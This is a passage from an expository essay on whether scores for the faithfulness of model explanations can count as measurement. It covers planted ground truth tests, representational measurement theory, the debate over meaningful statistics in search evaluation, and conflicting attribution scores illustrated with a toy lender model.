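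### Testing scores against a known answer

Chan and colleagues suggested using simple, readable models in future tests, so that the correct explanation would be known. This approach is called planted ground truth. For example, Rawal and colleagues tested AXE using models built to mislead LIME and SHAP.

Wang and Wang tested the pointing game with a linear model that recognises handwritten digits. Each pixel adds its brightness multiplied by a weight to a digit's score, so its exact contribution is known. They changed the weights of one corner pixel so that it contributed the most to every digit's score. Because this raised all the scores equally, the model's decisions and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of a heatmap lies on the object, and its result fell from 100% to 0%, although the explanation was exactly right both times. This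 is clear evidence that the pointing game doesn't measure faithfulness. Deletion does work for a linear model if the researcher measures the fall in the score of the class being explained, but it can fail if she measures the fall in accuracy instead.

Planting the answer in the data does not guarantee that the network will use it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, each with one shape in the centre and another near the edge, intending both shapes to matter. The network classified both images correctly, even when shown only the shapes near the edge, but did no better than guessing when shown only the central shapes. An explanation that highlighted both shapes would have matched the researchers' plan but misdescribed the network.

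Zhang and colleagues therefore set the network's weights by hand as well. Their main network takes a picture with patches of four colours, counts the pixels of each colour, and outputs the most common one. Every pixel of the winning colour counts equally for the decision, every pixel of another colour counts against it, and the background has no effect. They also built a one-colour network that counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number, such as 30.

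One study ranked attribution methods by how closely their heatmaps matched the correct pixels. It then used rank correlation to compare this ranking with those from insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which is closely related to faithfulness correlation. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they have no relationship.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
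|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Four colours, unfamiliar colours disturb the count | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Four colours, unfamiliar colours have no effect | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The near-perfect results for the one-colour network are less impressive than they look. Ordinary deletion doesn't work on this network, because removing 30 white pixels leaves the remainder unchanged, so the researchers adapted the scores to remove one pixel at a time and record whether the output changed at each step. As they acknowledge, this amounts to counting the white pixels removed, which are the correct answer. The ranking also included random and constant heatmaps, which any sensible score should put near the bottom.

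The four-colour tests use the scores in something closer to their usual form. These pictures have a very dark grey background, and the scores replaced removed pixels with pure black, following common practice. The two colours are hard to tell apart by eye, but the network had not been built to handle black. In one version, any unfamiliar colour added stray signals to the count, imitating the erratic behaviour of trained networks on strange inputs. Insertion's ranking then had almost no relationship to the correct one.

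The exact size of this effect is uncertain. Correlations calculated from the eight methods' ranks in the appendix to *AttributionLab* are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 with the stray signals, and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 without them. Both sets of figures show better agreement when unfamiliar colours have no effect. But the two versions also used different correct answers. The version with stray signals treated only pixels of the winning colour as correct, while the version without them also included pixels that counted against the decision. One method, IBA, came second by the narrower standard and last by the broader one, so part of the improvement may come from the change of standard.

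### Do these results apply to trained models?

The main objection to planted ground truth is that a score might work on a hand-built network and fail on a trained one, or the reverse. Zhang and colleagues concede that their networks do not fully resemble trained ones. The one-colour network is comparable in size to a small image classifier, with 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. The main difference is that a person designed every step of its computation, whereas a trained network may combine features in ways that nobody planned.

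Even results from one trained model may not carry over to a new situation. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define faithfulness partly by whether cases with the same explanation get the same output, which depends on which cases come up. An explanation of an animal recogniser could reasonably ignore marsupials if people use the system in North America, but not in Australia. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that faithfulness may need to be reassessed in each new setting, and the same seems true of tests of a faithfulness score.

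One reply is that a failed test is more informative than a passed one. A single network on which a score fails, even one built by hand, refutes the claim that the score works for networks in general. Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to attribution methods, and do not treat a pass as a guarantee. The argument is sound against general claims, but a bank wants to know whether the score works on its own model, which may not have the feature that caused the failure.

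A built model can show why a score fails. Zhang and colleagues could switch the stray signals in theirs on and off, which is impossible with an ordinary trained network. The experiment by Madsen and colleagues with hidden words is separate evidence that trained networks have the same weakness. If a fault has a known cause and that cause is present in trained models, it is reasonable to expect the fault there too, though we can't tell from this how large it will be.

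Zhang and colleagues also compared some of their findings with heatmaps for a trained VGG-16 and saw similar patterns. That check is weak because it relies on people looking at heatmaps and tests the attribution methods, not the scores. Trained models that are simple enough to read, like Wang and Wang's digit recogniser, avoid the problem of artificial weights but lack most of the complexity that makes explanations necessary.

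Later work has mostly added to the doubts. In the 2025 tests of AXE, both rival scores sometimes ranked the false explanation higher. Another 2025 study, by Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, concluded that existing metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". *XAI-Units* (2025) offers unit tests, small checks like those programmers run on software, but they test explanation methods, not the scores.

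A more realistic model would not remove the need to decide what an attribution's numbers are supposed to mean. Zhang and colleagues made each relevant pixel add the same amount to the count of its colour, which left little doubt about what a correct heatmap should show. We know the toy lender's formula just as well, but it doesn't determine whether short history and high utilization should get 2 points each, as in A, or 4 each, as in B. Somebody has to decide that before using the lender to test a score.

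## What does measurement theory require of a score?

Representational measurement theory is the most developed account of what justifies assigning numbers to a property. It holds that numbers measure a property when they preserve relations that people can observe among the things measured. Its standard reference is *Foundations of Measurement*, whose first volume Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky published in 1971. In a later, shorter account, *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes trace the subject from Greek geometry to experiments on loudness and warn against reading more into numbers than the underlying observations contain.

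### From rods to numbers

Suppose you have a pile of straight rods and no ruler. You can put two rods side by side to see which is longer, and you can lay two end to end to make a longer one. The rods, together with these two observable relations, form an empirical relational structure. Measuring length means giving each rod a number φ such that, for any rods a and b,

φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b

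φ(a and b end to end) = φ(a) + φ(b)

A mapping that preserves the observed relations is a homomorphism. It can give two different rods the same number, and should if they are equally long.

You can find the numbers by choosing one rod as the unit, making copies of it, and counting how many copies, laid end to end, match each of the other rods. This works only because rods satisfy certain conditions. If a is longer than b and b is longer than c, then a is longer than c. The order in which you lay down two rods doesn't change their combined length. Adding the same rod to both sides of a comparison never reverses it, and enough copies of even a very short rod will match or exceed any long one. A representation theorem states that a suitable φ exists whenever a set of such conditions holds. In 1901, Otto Hölder proved the classic one for properties like length.

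The conditions are claims about the world, so they can be false. Pouring water at 40 °C into water at 20 °C doesn't produce water at 60 °C, so pouring doesn't add temperatures the way laying objects end to end adds their lengths.

A uniqueness theorem then shows which other ways of assigning numbers would work. If φ works for rods, so does any positive multiple of it, such as the same lengths in inches, and nothing else does. Squaring all the lengths would keep the rods in order, but two 1-metre rods laid end to end would then get 4 instead of 1 + 1. The ratio of two rods' lengths is therefore a fact about the rods, because it is the same in every unit, while the number 6 on a rod means nothing without a unit.

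### Scale types and meaningful statements

Kinds of measurement differ in how much freedom remains in assigning the numbers. The psychologist S. S. Stevens used this freedom to classify scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) and listed the statistics that suit each type.

| Scale type | Changes that leave the numbers equally valid | Example | Suitable average |
|---|---|---|---|
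| Nominal | Any relabelling that keeps different things different | Football players' numbers | Most common value |
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Median |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius | Mean |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Mean |

Later theorists used this to define a meaningful statement about measurements as one that stays true or stays false under every permissible transformation of the scale. A meaningful statement can be false. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) gives the example that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, which is false in both kilograms and pounds. By contrast, "today is twice as hot as yesterday" is not meaningful in Celsius. It seems true when the temperature goes from 10 °C to 20 °C, but in Fahrenheit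 those temperatures are 50 and 68, and 68 is not twice 50.

Averaging scores causes the most problems. Suppose a score ranks explanations without measuring how much better one is than another, and we use it to compare two explanation methods on two inputs.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Mean | Mean of the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Method 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

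Method 1 has the higher mean, but taking the square root of all four scores gives method 2 the higher mean without changing the order of the scores. If the score conveys only order, the two versions are equally valid, so "method 1 is better on average" is not meaningful. Testing on thousands of inputs would not necessarily help, because the reversal is not due to chance. We can still say that each method scores higher on one input.

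Some comparisons of means hold even with ordinal scores. When each method's results are sorted from lowest to highest, if one method is at least as high at every position and higher at one or more, its mean will be higher after any transformation that strictly preserves order. Here method 2 has the better low score and method 1 has the better high score, so which method has the higher mean depends on how much a gain at the bottom is worth compared with a gain at the top.

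Stevens himself was fairly relaxed about this rule. He thought that most scales psychologists used were ordinal and that averaging them was, strictly speaking, improper, but he saw little good in banning a practice that often led to fruitful results. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician, mocked even this mild version of the rule with a story about football numbers, arguing that numbers "don't remember where they come from" and that statistics work on them regardless. That is true of the arithmetic, but Ernest Adams and colleagues argued that although no calculation is improper in itself, a conclusion drawn from it may not be meaningful. For example, anyone can average the shirt numbers of two football teams, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the team with the higher average has better players.

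### Measuring without laying things end to end

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensations could be measured. Its members still disagreed when it reported in 1940. The physicist Norman Campbell held that all measurement ultimately depends on an operation like laying rods end to end. Nobody can combine two sensations of loudness that way, so on his view psychologists could not measure them. Stevens replied by defining measurement much more loosely, as any assignment of numerals to things according to rules.

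The representational theorists, as Luce and Suppes describe them, agreed with Campbell that the rules need a basis in observation, but denied that the observations have to include a way of combining things. Their best evidence was additive conjoint measurement, which the economist Gérard Debreu worked out in 1960 and Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed independently in 1964. It starts from a property that depends on two factors, and requires only that people can rank the combinations of those factors.

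For example, a person might rank nine offers of money that differ in amount or wait. In this invented ranking, 9 marks the offer she likes best.

| | In a month | In a week | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| £20 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| £30 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

We want a value f for each amount and a value g for each wait such that she always prefers the offer with the larger f + g. One necessary condition is independence. If she prefers £20 to £10 with one wait, she must prefer it with every wait, and her preference between two waits must likewise be the same for every amount. The table satisfies this condition because the ranks rise along every row and down every column.

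The toy lender's formula fails this condition because a short history adds points only when utilization is high. No rescaling of the points could turn the joint effect of those two factors into a sum of separate effects.

Independence is not enough, however. Double cancellation is a second condition, and it applies to any amounts a, b and c and any waits x, y and z:

if (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x)

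If we write the first two comparisons as inequalities between sums and add them, f(b) and g(y) appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the third comparison.

The woman's ranking breaks this rule. She prefers £10 in a week (3) to £20 in a month (2), so getting the money in a week instead of a month is worth more to her than going from £10 to £20. She also prefers £20 today (8) to £30 in a week (7), so getting it today instead of in a week is worth more than going from £20 to £30. Together, these preferences imply that getting it today instead of in a month should be worth more than going from £10 to £30. Yet she ranks £10 today (4) below £30 in a month (6). No pair of values f and g can reproduce her preferences, even though they are orderly.

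When both conditions hold, along with some technical ones that rule out gaps and infinitely large differences, f and g exist and are interval scales with a common unit. The construction resembles the one for rods. Suppose another person finds £10 in a week exactly as good as £14 in a month, and £14 in a week just as good as £19 in a month. The steps from £10 to £14 and from £14 to £19 then have equal value, because each makes up for the same extra wait. Repeating this gives a series of equal units, like the marks on a ruler, although nobody has combined any two offers. The task is easier in one respect with three or more factors, because double cancellation then follows from a suitably strengthened version of independence.

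### The argument over search engines

Researchers in information retrieval (IR), the study of search, have already argued about what measurement theory requires of a score. Like researchers who score explanations, they run competing systems on many cases, compute a score for each case and average the results. People usually label which documents are relevant to a query, but a formula then computes the scores.

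Two basic measures are precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of the relevant documents that the system returned. In 1974 the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen used conjoint measurement to combine them, treating effectiveness as the joint effect of two factors. That work led to the F-measure, whose most common form is

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

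Suppose a system returns ten documents, five of them relevant, and misses another fifteen relevant ones. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F is about 0.33. Taking reciprocals shows the additive structure, since 1/F is the average of 1/precision and 1/recall. Here that is the average of 2 and 4, which is 3.

Most later measures also depend on where in the list the relevant documents appear. Reciprocal rank, the simplest, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. Average precision takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages the results. Researchers then average these scores over queries, so it matters what type of scale the scores are on.

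Changing a score's scale can change which system has the better average, even if it preserves the order of individual scores. Stephen Robertson found an example in blind feedback, which assumes that a search's top results are relevant and uses them to expand the query. Blind feedback improved search according to the ordinary mean of average precision but harmed it according to the geometric mean, which amounts to averaging the logarithms, an order-preserving change. Robertson concluded that without a reason to think that equal steps on one version correspond to equal improvements, neither version is more valid, and a disagreement between them means that they measure different things.

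Ferrante and colleagues took a stricter approach. They started from two operations on a list of results: replacing an irrelevant document with a relevant one, and moving a relevant document above an irrelevant one. No common measure gives a list a worse score after either change. But for many pairs of lists, these operations can't turn one list into the other. For example, one list of four might have relevant documents in positions 1 and 2, and another in positions 2, 3 and 4. Precision is higher for the second list, while reciprocal rank is higher for the first.

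They then asked whether each measure's possible values are equally spaced, which they consider essential to an interval scale. For a single query, precision, recall and the F-measure met this condition, but average precision and several other popular measures did not. To illustrate the danger, they imagined two systems answering two queries. System A puts the first relevant document in position 1 for one query and position 4 for the other, while system B puts it in position 2 both times. A has the better mean reciprocal rank (0.625 versus 0.5), but B has the better mean position (2 versus 2.5).

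Recall has another problem, even if it is accepted as an interval scale. If a query has one relevant document, finding it raises recall by 1, but if the query has three, finding one raises recall by only a third. Recall therefore uses a different unit for each query. On any one query in a standard test collection, precision and recall put the systems in the same order, but after averaging over queries, the rank correlation between the two orderings was only 0.86.

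Ferrante and colleagues propose replacing each score with its position among all the values the measure can take, so that neighbouring values are equally far apart. On results from several test collections, this changed the order of the averages and, overall, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The choice of scale therefore matters in practice, but the experiment can't show which set of decisions was correct.

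Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, objected that unequal spacing is no defect if there is an outside reason for each number. His example is a university with four grades of professor, who earn $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. The grades are ordinal and the salaries are unevenly spaced, but if the university employs one, four, three and two people in those grades, in that order, their average pay of $825 is still a meaningful figure. Moffat regards a search measure as a similar mapping, from lists of results to their usefulness for some group of users. Respacing the numbers distorts valid findings if they already match that usefulness, and is unlikely to help if they don't.

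Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) replied in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that Moffat had misunderstood interval scales and overlooked meaningfulness altogether. The formal definition they cite includes a solvability condition, which says that if one gap between objects is larger than another, there must be objects that mark off the smaller gap inside the larger one. They take this to require equally spaced objects, and therefore equally spaced numbers.

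Moffat seems to be right about spacing. The temperatures 2, 4, 8 and 36 °C are unevenly spaced, but they are still on an interval scale because other temperatures exist between them. Whether the same is true of search results depends on what the measure is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to measure a property of the lists themselves, the number of lists is limited and nothing lies between neighbouring ones. If it is supposed to measure usefulness to people, intermediate amounts make sense, but supporting the measure then requires evidence about people.

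Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 when the first relevant document moves from first place to second, and by another 0.5 if it then disappears from the results. Averaging reciprocal ranks treats these losses as equal, which may be true for some users but is surely false for others. Moffat accepts that such claims need support from users' perceptions or from data on usefulness. Equal spacing needs just as much support, since it assumes that every step between neighbouring values is worth the same. Until somebody has that evidence, it is safest to follow Robertson's advice to check whether a conclusion still holds under other transformations that keep the order, and to be suspicious if it doesn't.

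### Must every measurement meet these conditions?

Operationalism avoids the whole problem by holding that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who proposed it in 1927, accepted that length measured with a ruler and length measured with light pulses are, strictly, two concepts. On this view a faithfulness score cannot measure the wrong thing, because it measures whatever its formula computes, and this is also the main objection to the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* lists among operationalism's difficulties that it makes every procedure automatically reliable and multiplies concepts without limit. Operationalism also doesn't explain why scientists speak of errors and try to reduce them. Most philosophers who write about the meaning of quantities have therefore avoided it.

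The psychologist and methodologist Denny Borsboom argued in *Measuring the Mind* (2005) that the representational theory explains how to construct a scale from orderly data but gives no satisfactory account of error and leaves out the property itself. In 2004, he and two colleagues had proposed a simpler test of validity, which requires that the property exist and that differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer passes because heat makes the liquid expand. A homomorphism alone doesn't guarantee this causal link. The question of scale type still matters, because a badly marked thermometer also responds to heat.

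Error is a difficulty for the representational theory. Even with rods, a may look the same length as b, and b the same as c, while a is visibly longer than c. People's judgments are much noisier, and a single inconsistent answer is enough to violate a condition such as double cancellation. Psychologists have made little use of conjoint measurement, partly for this reason and partly because the mathematics is difficult.

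Most of them use latent-variable models instead. These treat ability, for example, as an unobserved quantity that affects how likely someone is to answer each question correctly. In the Rasch model, one of the simplest,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the probability of a correct answer. Error is built in, because even an able person will sometimes get an easy question wrong. Some researchers regard the model as conjoint measurement with chance added, since a person and a question jointly determine p and their contributions combine additively. Others dispute this. The model does assume the additive form that conjoint measurement would test, so researchers still have to check whether the data fit.

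Philosophers still disagree about the purpose of the representational theory. Rizza (2025) argues that several recent assessments have obscured that purpose by detaching the theory from the scientific work that motivated it. This defence is partly persuasive, because the theory can identify what would have to be true for a difference or an average to mean something even if it doesn't describe everything scientists do when they measure.

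Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, gives it roughly that role. He complains that AI evaluation is a "wild-west" of results that nobody can compare, and proposes combining representational theory with the mathematics of probability, the engineering of standard units and the latent-variable methods of psychology. In his classification, a leaderboard is only ordinal, a capability score from a latent-variable model might be an interval scale, and training time and energy use are ratio scales. He counts interpretability among the attributes that are at best partly overlapping or ill-defined.

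The paper is an outline and doesn't construct a scale for any of these attributes. It does offer a practical rule that every measurement claim should specify the things being measured, the number system, the mapping between them and the transformations that leave the claim's meaning unchanged. Perrier also recognises that the first step may fail. If one AI system is better at some tasks and worse at others, there may be no single order for the numbers to preserve.

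## Does faithfulness meet the requirements of measurement theory?

Perrier's worry that there may be no single order among AI systems applies to explanations too. Numbers can measure faithfulness only if they preserve an observable relation, "more faithful than". It is easy to observe that one rod is longer than another, but it is less obvious how to compare the faithfulness of two explanations.

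### Where could the ordering come from?

Researchers tend to assume the relation "more faithful than" instead of observing it. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) follows Chan and colleagues in using separate symbols for "u is more faithful than v" and "the score ranks u above v", and then counts how often the two agree. Measurement theory also requires this separation. But in the pairs it counts, one explanation is already labelled "faithful" and the other "unfaithful". The paper extends the method to explanations in words by using edited models. An edit might settle a comparison between a true statement and a false one, but the rationales P = {delinquency, inquiries} and Q = {short history, delinquency} both name factors that the toy lender scored.

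If people ranked explanations by looking at them, the rankings would measure plausibility. The obvious alternative is to change the applicant's file, run the lender's model again and measure how far her score falls. Everyone who makes the same change will get the same result. The order of the falls doesn't depend on the units either. Her original score is fixed, so a larger fall means a lower remaining score, and converting the scores from points into probabilities would leave the order unchanged.

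Any single test of this kind gives a complete order. Of two rationales, either one has the higher comprehensiveness or they tie, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C. But any numerical score would meet this requirement, even the number of letters in a rationale, because the order is defined by the scores themselves. Unless we accept operationalism and define faithfulness as whatever the test measures, we still need a reason to think that the test orders rationales by faithfulness.

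### Two tests and a partial order

One could use several tests and see where they agree. The table gives comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss for every pair of factors the lender could name.

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Q = {h, d}, or {u, d} | 7 | 6.5 |
| {h, q}, or {u, q} | 6.5 | 7 |
| P = {d, q} | 5.5 | 4 |
| {h, u} | 4 | 5.5 |

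Suppose that one rationale counts as more faithful than another if it is at least as good on both tests and better on at least one. Then Q is more faithful than {h, q}, and P is more faithful than {h, u}. But the tests rank P and Q in opposite orders, so neither counts as more faithful than the other. Of the fifteen possible pairs of the six rationales, five have a more faithful member, two are exact ties, and eight are ranked in opposite orders by the two tests.

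The result is a partial order, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. Assigning each rationale a single number can't represent this order, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Giving unranked rationales the same number doesn't work either. P is unranked against both Q and {h, q}, so all three would have to share a number, even though Q beats {h, q} on both tests.

The conflict doesn't mean that either test is faulty. Comprehensiveness measures roughly whether the named factors are necessary for the score, and sufficiency loss whether they are sufficient. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that these are converse relations in logic: x is sufficient for y if x implies y, and necessary for y if y implies x. The applicant's short history is necessary for 4 of her points but not sufficient for any of them.

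More tests can break exact ties, but they can't resolve a conflict between the first two, and they can create new conflicts. Suppose a third test corrects the named factors one at a time and averages the falls. Then {h, u} gets 4 and P gets 2.75, so P is no longer clearly better than {h, u}. Q still beats {h, q}, by 3.5 to 3.25, because the only difference between them is that Q includes delinquency instead of inquiries, and delinquency adds half a point more whatever else is in the file. Even a partial order can therefore justify rejecting some explanations.

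Longer rationales don't solve the problem unless they include every factor. Among three-factor rationales, {h, d, q} has the better comprehensiveness (9.5 against 7), but {h, u, d} has the better sufficiency loss (2.5 against 4). A list of all four factors gets a perfect result on both tests but no longer picks out the principal reasons.

### Trading one test against the other

A single number needs a rule for how much of one quality is worth giving up to get more of the other. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the rule explicit with a weight α between 0 and 1:

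combined loss = α × (sufficiency loss) + (1 − α) × (score that remains without the named features, above the baseline)

A lower combined loss is better. P loses 4 points on each part, so its combined loss is 4 whatever the weight α on the first part. Q loses 6.5 points on the first part and 2.5 on the second, so its combined loss is 2.5 + 4α. Q is therefore better if α is below 0.375, and P is better if α is above it.

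The paper found that the weight also matters for trained models. With a model that predicted Californians' incomes from ten features, the best set of features could change considerably as α changed. The effect was clearer with a model that detects bleeding in brain scans. The regions chosen for sufficiency covered one or two of the bleeds but never all of them, presumably because one bleed is enough for a positive result. The regions chosen for necessity covered at least part of every bleed, since any bleed left visible could still produce a positive result. A doctor who wants to see everything the model responded to would probably prefer the regions chosen for necessity, but the formula doesn't account for that preference. The paper leaves the weight to the user and warns that the wrong choice could hide the reasons for a prediction.

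The result depends on the units as well as the weight. Suppose the lender converts its points into a probability of default p using log(p / (1 − p)) = points − 5, so that 5 points means a 50% chance. With α = 0.3, Q has the lower combined loss in points (3.7 against 4), but P has the lower combined loss in probabilities (0.29 against 0.31). The conversion preserves the order on each test but changes the sizes of the differences, which also affect a weighted sum. Anyone using a weighted sum therefore needs a reason for choosing points or probabilities.

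*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that classify networks of linked items, such as molecules. It defines an explanation's degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of its degrees of sufficiency and necessity, the same kind of average as the F-measure in search. Faithfulness is therefore zero whenever either part is zero. For example, a model might output "yes" for any network with at least one link. If a network has several links, an explanation that names one of them is completely sufficient for the answer. But removing that link doesn't change the answer, because the others remain, so both necessity and faithfulness are zero. An ordinary average would give the explanation one half. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025), which also covers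 such models, warns that existing faithfulness metrics are "not interchangeable".

Conjoint measurement can put two factors on a common scale, but it starts from an observed ranking of their combinations. Here, that would be a ranking of rationales with different mixtures of comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss, which we don't have. Running the lender's model gives each rationale's score on each test, but no further run will establish how many points on one test are worth a point on the other.

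The exchange rate therefore has to come from a convention or from the purpose of the explanation. If it came from the purpose, somebody would have to decide what the explanation is for, but a computer could then calculate the score without further help. This would not bring back the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, because nobody would have to judge whether an explanation looks right.

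### Can one number per feature keep the effects in order?

An attribution contains more information than a rationale, so we might hope it avoids these conflicts. Suppose we require only that its entries add up to a larger total for sets of factors whose removal lowers the score more. The totals don't have to predict how far the score will fall.

| Factors removed | Observed fall | Sum of A's entries | Sum of B's entries |
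|---|---|---|---|
| h | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| h and u | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| d and u | 7 | 5 | 7 |

Removing a short history lowers the score more than removing delinquency. But if we remove high utilization as well, the comparison reverses, and the history has the smaller effect. Let φ(h) be the attribution's entry for history, and so on. To preserve the order of the observed falls, we need

φ(h) > φ(d)

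φ(h) + φ(u) < φ(d) + φ(u)

Subtracting φ(u) from both sides of the lower line gives φ(h) < φ(d), which contradicts the upper line. A gets only the comparison between pairs right, and B only the comparison between single factors. Any other attribution, whichever method produced it, must also get at least one of these comparisons wrong. The argument depends only on the order of the falls, so converting the points into probabilities wouldn't help.

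This violates independence whether factors are removed or added. In an otherwise empty file, delinquency adds 3 points and a short history adds none. If utilization is already high, delinquency still adds 3, but a short history adds 4.

The failure does not always occur. If a lender used only delinquency and inquiries, their effects would be additive, and the entries 3 and 2.5 would predict the result of every removal. If interactions were weak, the order might still be right even though the sums were slightly wrong. Whether a list of separate numbers is adequate therefore depends on the model, and researchers can test for reversals without asking anyone's opinion. With 30 features, removing each feature and each pair takes 465 runs. A single reversal would show that no attribution can put all the effects in order, though larger groups could still contain reversals if these runs found none.

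One remedy is to add interaction terms, which are numbers that apply only to particular combinations of factors. If B's entries, (4, 4, 3, 2.5), gain a fifth number, −4, that applies when history and utilization are both removed, the predicted fall for that pair becomes 4 + 4 − 4 = 4, which is correct. The five numbers also give the exact fall for every other set of factors. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* scores subsets of features instead of single features, partly to detect and quantify interactions. Measurement theory also allows for interactions. In the late 1960s, David Krantz and Amos Tversky extended conjoint measurement to rules that multiply factors as well as add them.

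The drawback is length, since thirty features have 435 pairs and more than a billion possible groups. A complete list of their effects would copy the model's behaviour more than explain it. The toy lender has only one interaction, so its letter could say that a short history combined with high utilization added 4 points, delinquency added 3 and inquiries added 2.5. This would be short and accurate, and would tell the applicant more than either A or B. But somebody has to discover which factors belong together, and in a neural network they may not form such convenient groups.

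### Faithfulness as an incomplete requirement

Shanklin and colleagues give the most detailed account of why faithfulness scores conflict. They divide each score into three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the score sets beside the original. The assessment determines which responses from the model count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation combines the assessments into one number. In their general formula, which they call the faithfulness functional,

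faithfulness = aggregation, over all the comparisons, of the assessments

They rewrote eight existing scores in this form and proved that each rewritten version ranks explanations in the same order as the original. Six of the eight appeared in the toy lender example. The other two are prediction gap scores from a 2022 benchmark by Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, which add a little random noise to features instead of removing them.

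| Score | Comparisons | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Chosen alterations of the input | A small squared gap between predicted and observed falls | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of one size removed | Predicted and observed falls that vary together | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A large fall | One comparison only |
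| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more top-ranked features altered | A large fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Top-ranked features disturbed | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency loss | Only the named features kept | A high remaining score | One comparison only |
| Insertion | More and more top-ranked features restored | A high score | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | All other features disturbed | A small change in either direction | Mean |

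The table shows, for example, that comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve reward the same response but use different comparisons. The framework also sets four rules. The choice of altered inputs must not depend on the model's scores. The assessment may use the model only through its scores on the original and altered inputs. If the assessments are single numbers combined into a total, an improvement in one comparison must never lower that total. Finally, the explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessments.

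These rules keep the three parts separate, but they don't guarantee that a score is related to faithfulness. If we reversed the sign of comprehensiveness, it would give higher scores to rationales that name features the model ignores, and it would still satisfy every rule. The framework shows what a score tests, but users need a separate argument for why that is the right test.

Shanklin and colleagues call two scores rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders in at least one case. Their proof for infidelity, sufficiency loss and comprehensiveness uses a model with four features and a full score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, taking the two highest entries of each as its rationale.

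| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency loss (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Any two of the scores rank at least two attributions in opposite orders. The model is not unusual, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows that such conflicts can happen, but not how common they are in practice.

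Shanklin and colleagues say that scores could conflict for three reasons. One is that people might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness and privacy. For example, one person might require an explanation to match the model's internal computation, while another cares only about how the output responds to changes. When Claude explained how it added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school, which fits its answer but not the computation that researchers traced. These two people could disagree about whether that explanation is faithful, even if they had the same evidence.

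Alternatively, people might share a concept that is too vague to calculate and make it precise in different ways, which Shanklin and colleagues call a difference in specification. Two auditors might agree that the lender's letter must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but one takes "principal reasons" to mean factors that the score depends on and the other, factors that are enough to produce the score.

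Finally, people might agree on exactly what to measure but use imperfect indicators of it. The auditors might agree to replace a missing income with values typical of similar applicants, but estimate those values from different samples.

These two kinds of disagreement need different responses. If the auditors disagree because their samples differ, more data should bring their results together, and averaging might cancel some of the error. If they disagree because they asked different questions, averaging would only mix the answers, so they need to decide which question suits the purpose of the letter.

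Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight scores differ mainly in specification. All eight test an explanation against the model's scores, so they share a standard of accuracy, but they define different quantities and would disagree even if calculated perfectly. The researchers' best argument, which doesn't depend on the table, is that accuracy requires a definite claim and neither form of explanation supplies one. An attribution could be a prediction of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or just a way of choosing the top few, and its accuracy can't be fully assessed until someone specifies which.

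That argument is convincing, and it explains why the toy lender yields only a partial order. The case against rival concepts is weaker, because the researchers' own rules exclude any score that uses the model's internals. All eight scores are based on outputs, so they will appear to share a concept. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to scores of this general kind and leave open whether some choices, such as the baseline, belong to the specification or to the indicator.

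### A representation theorem for stability

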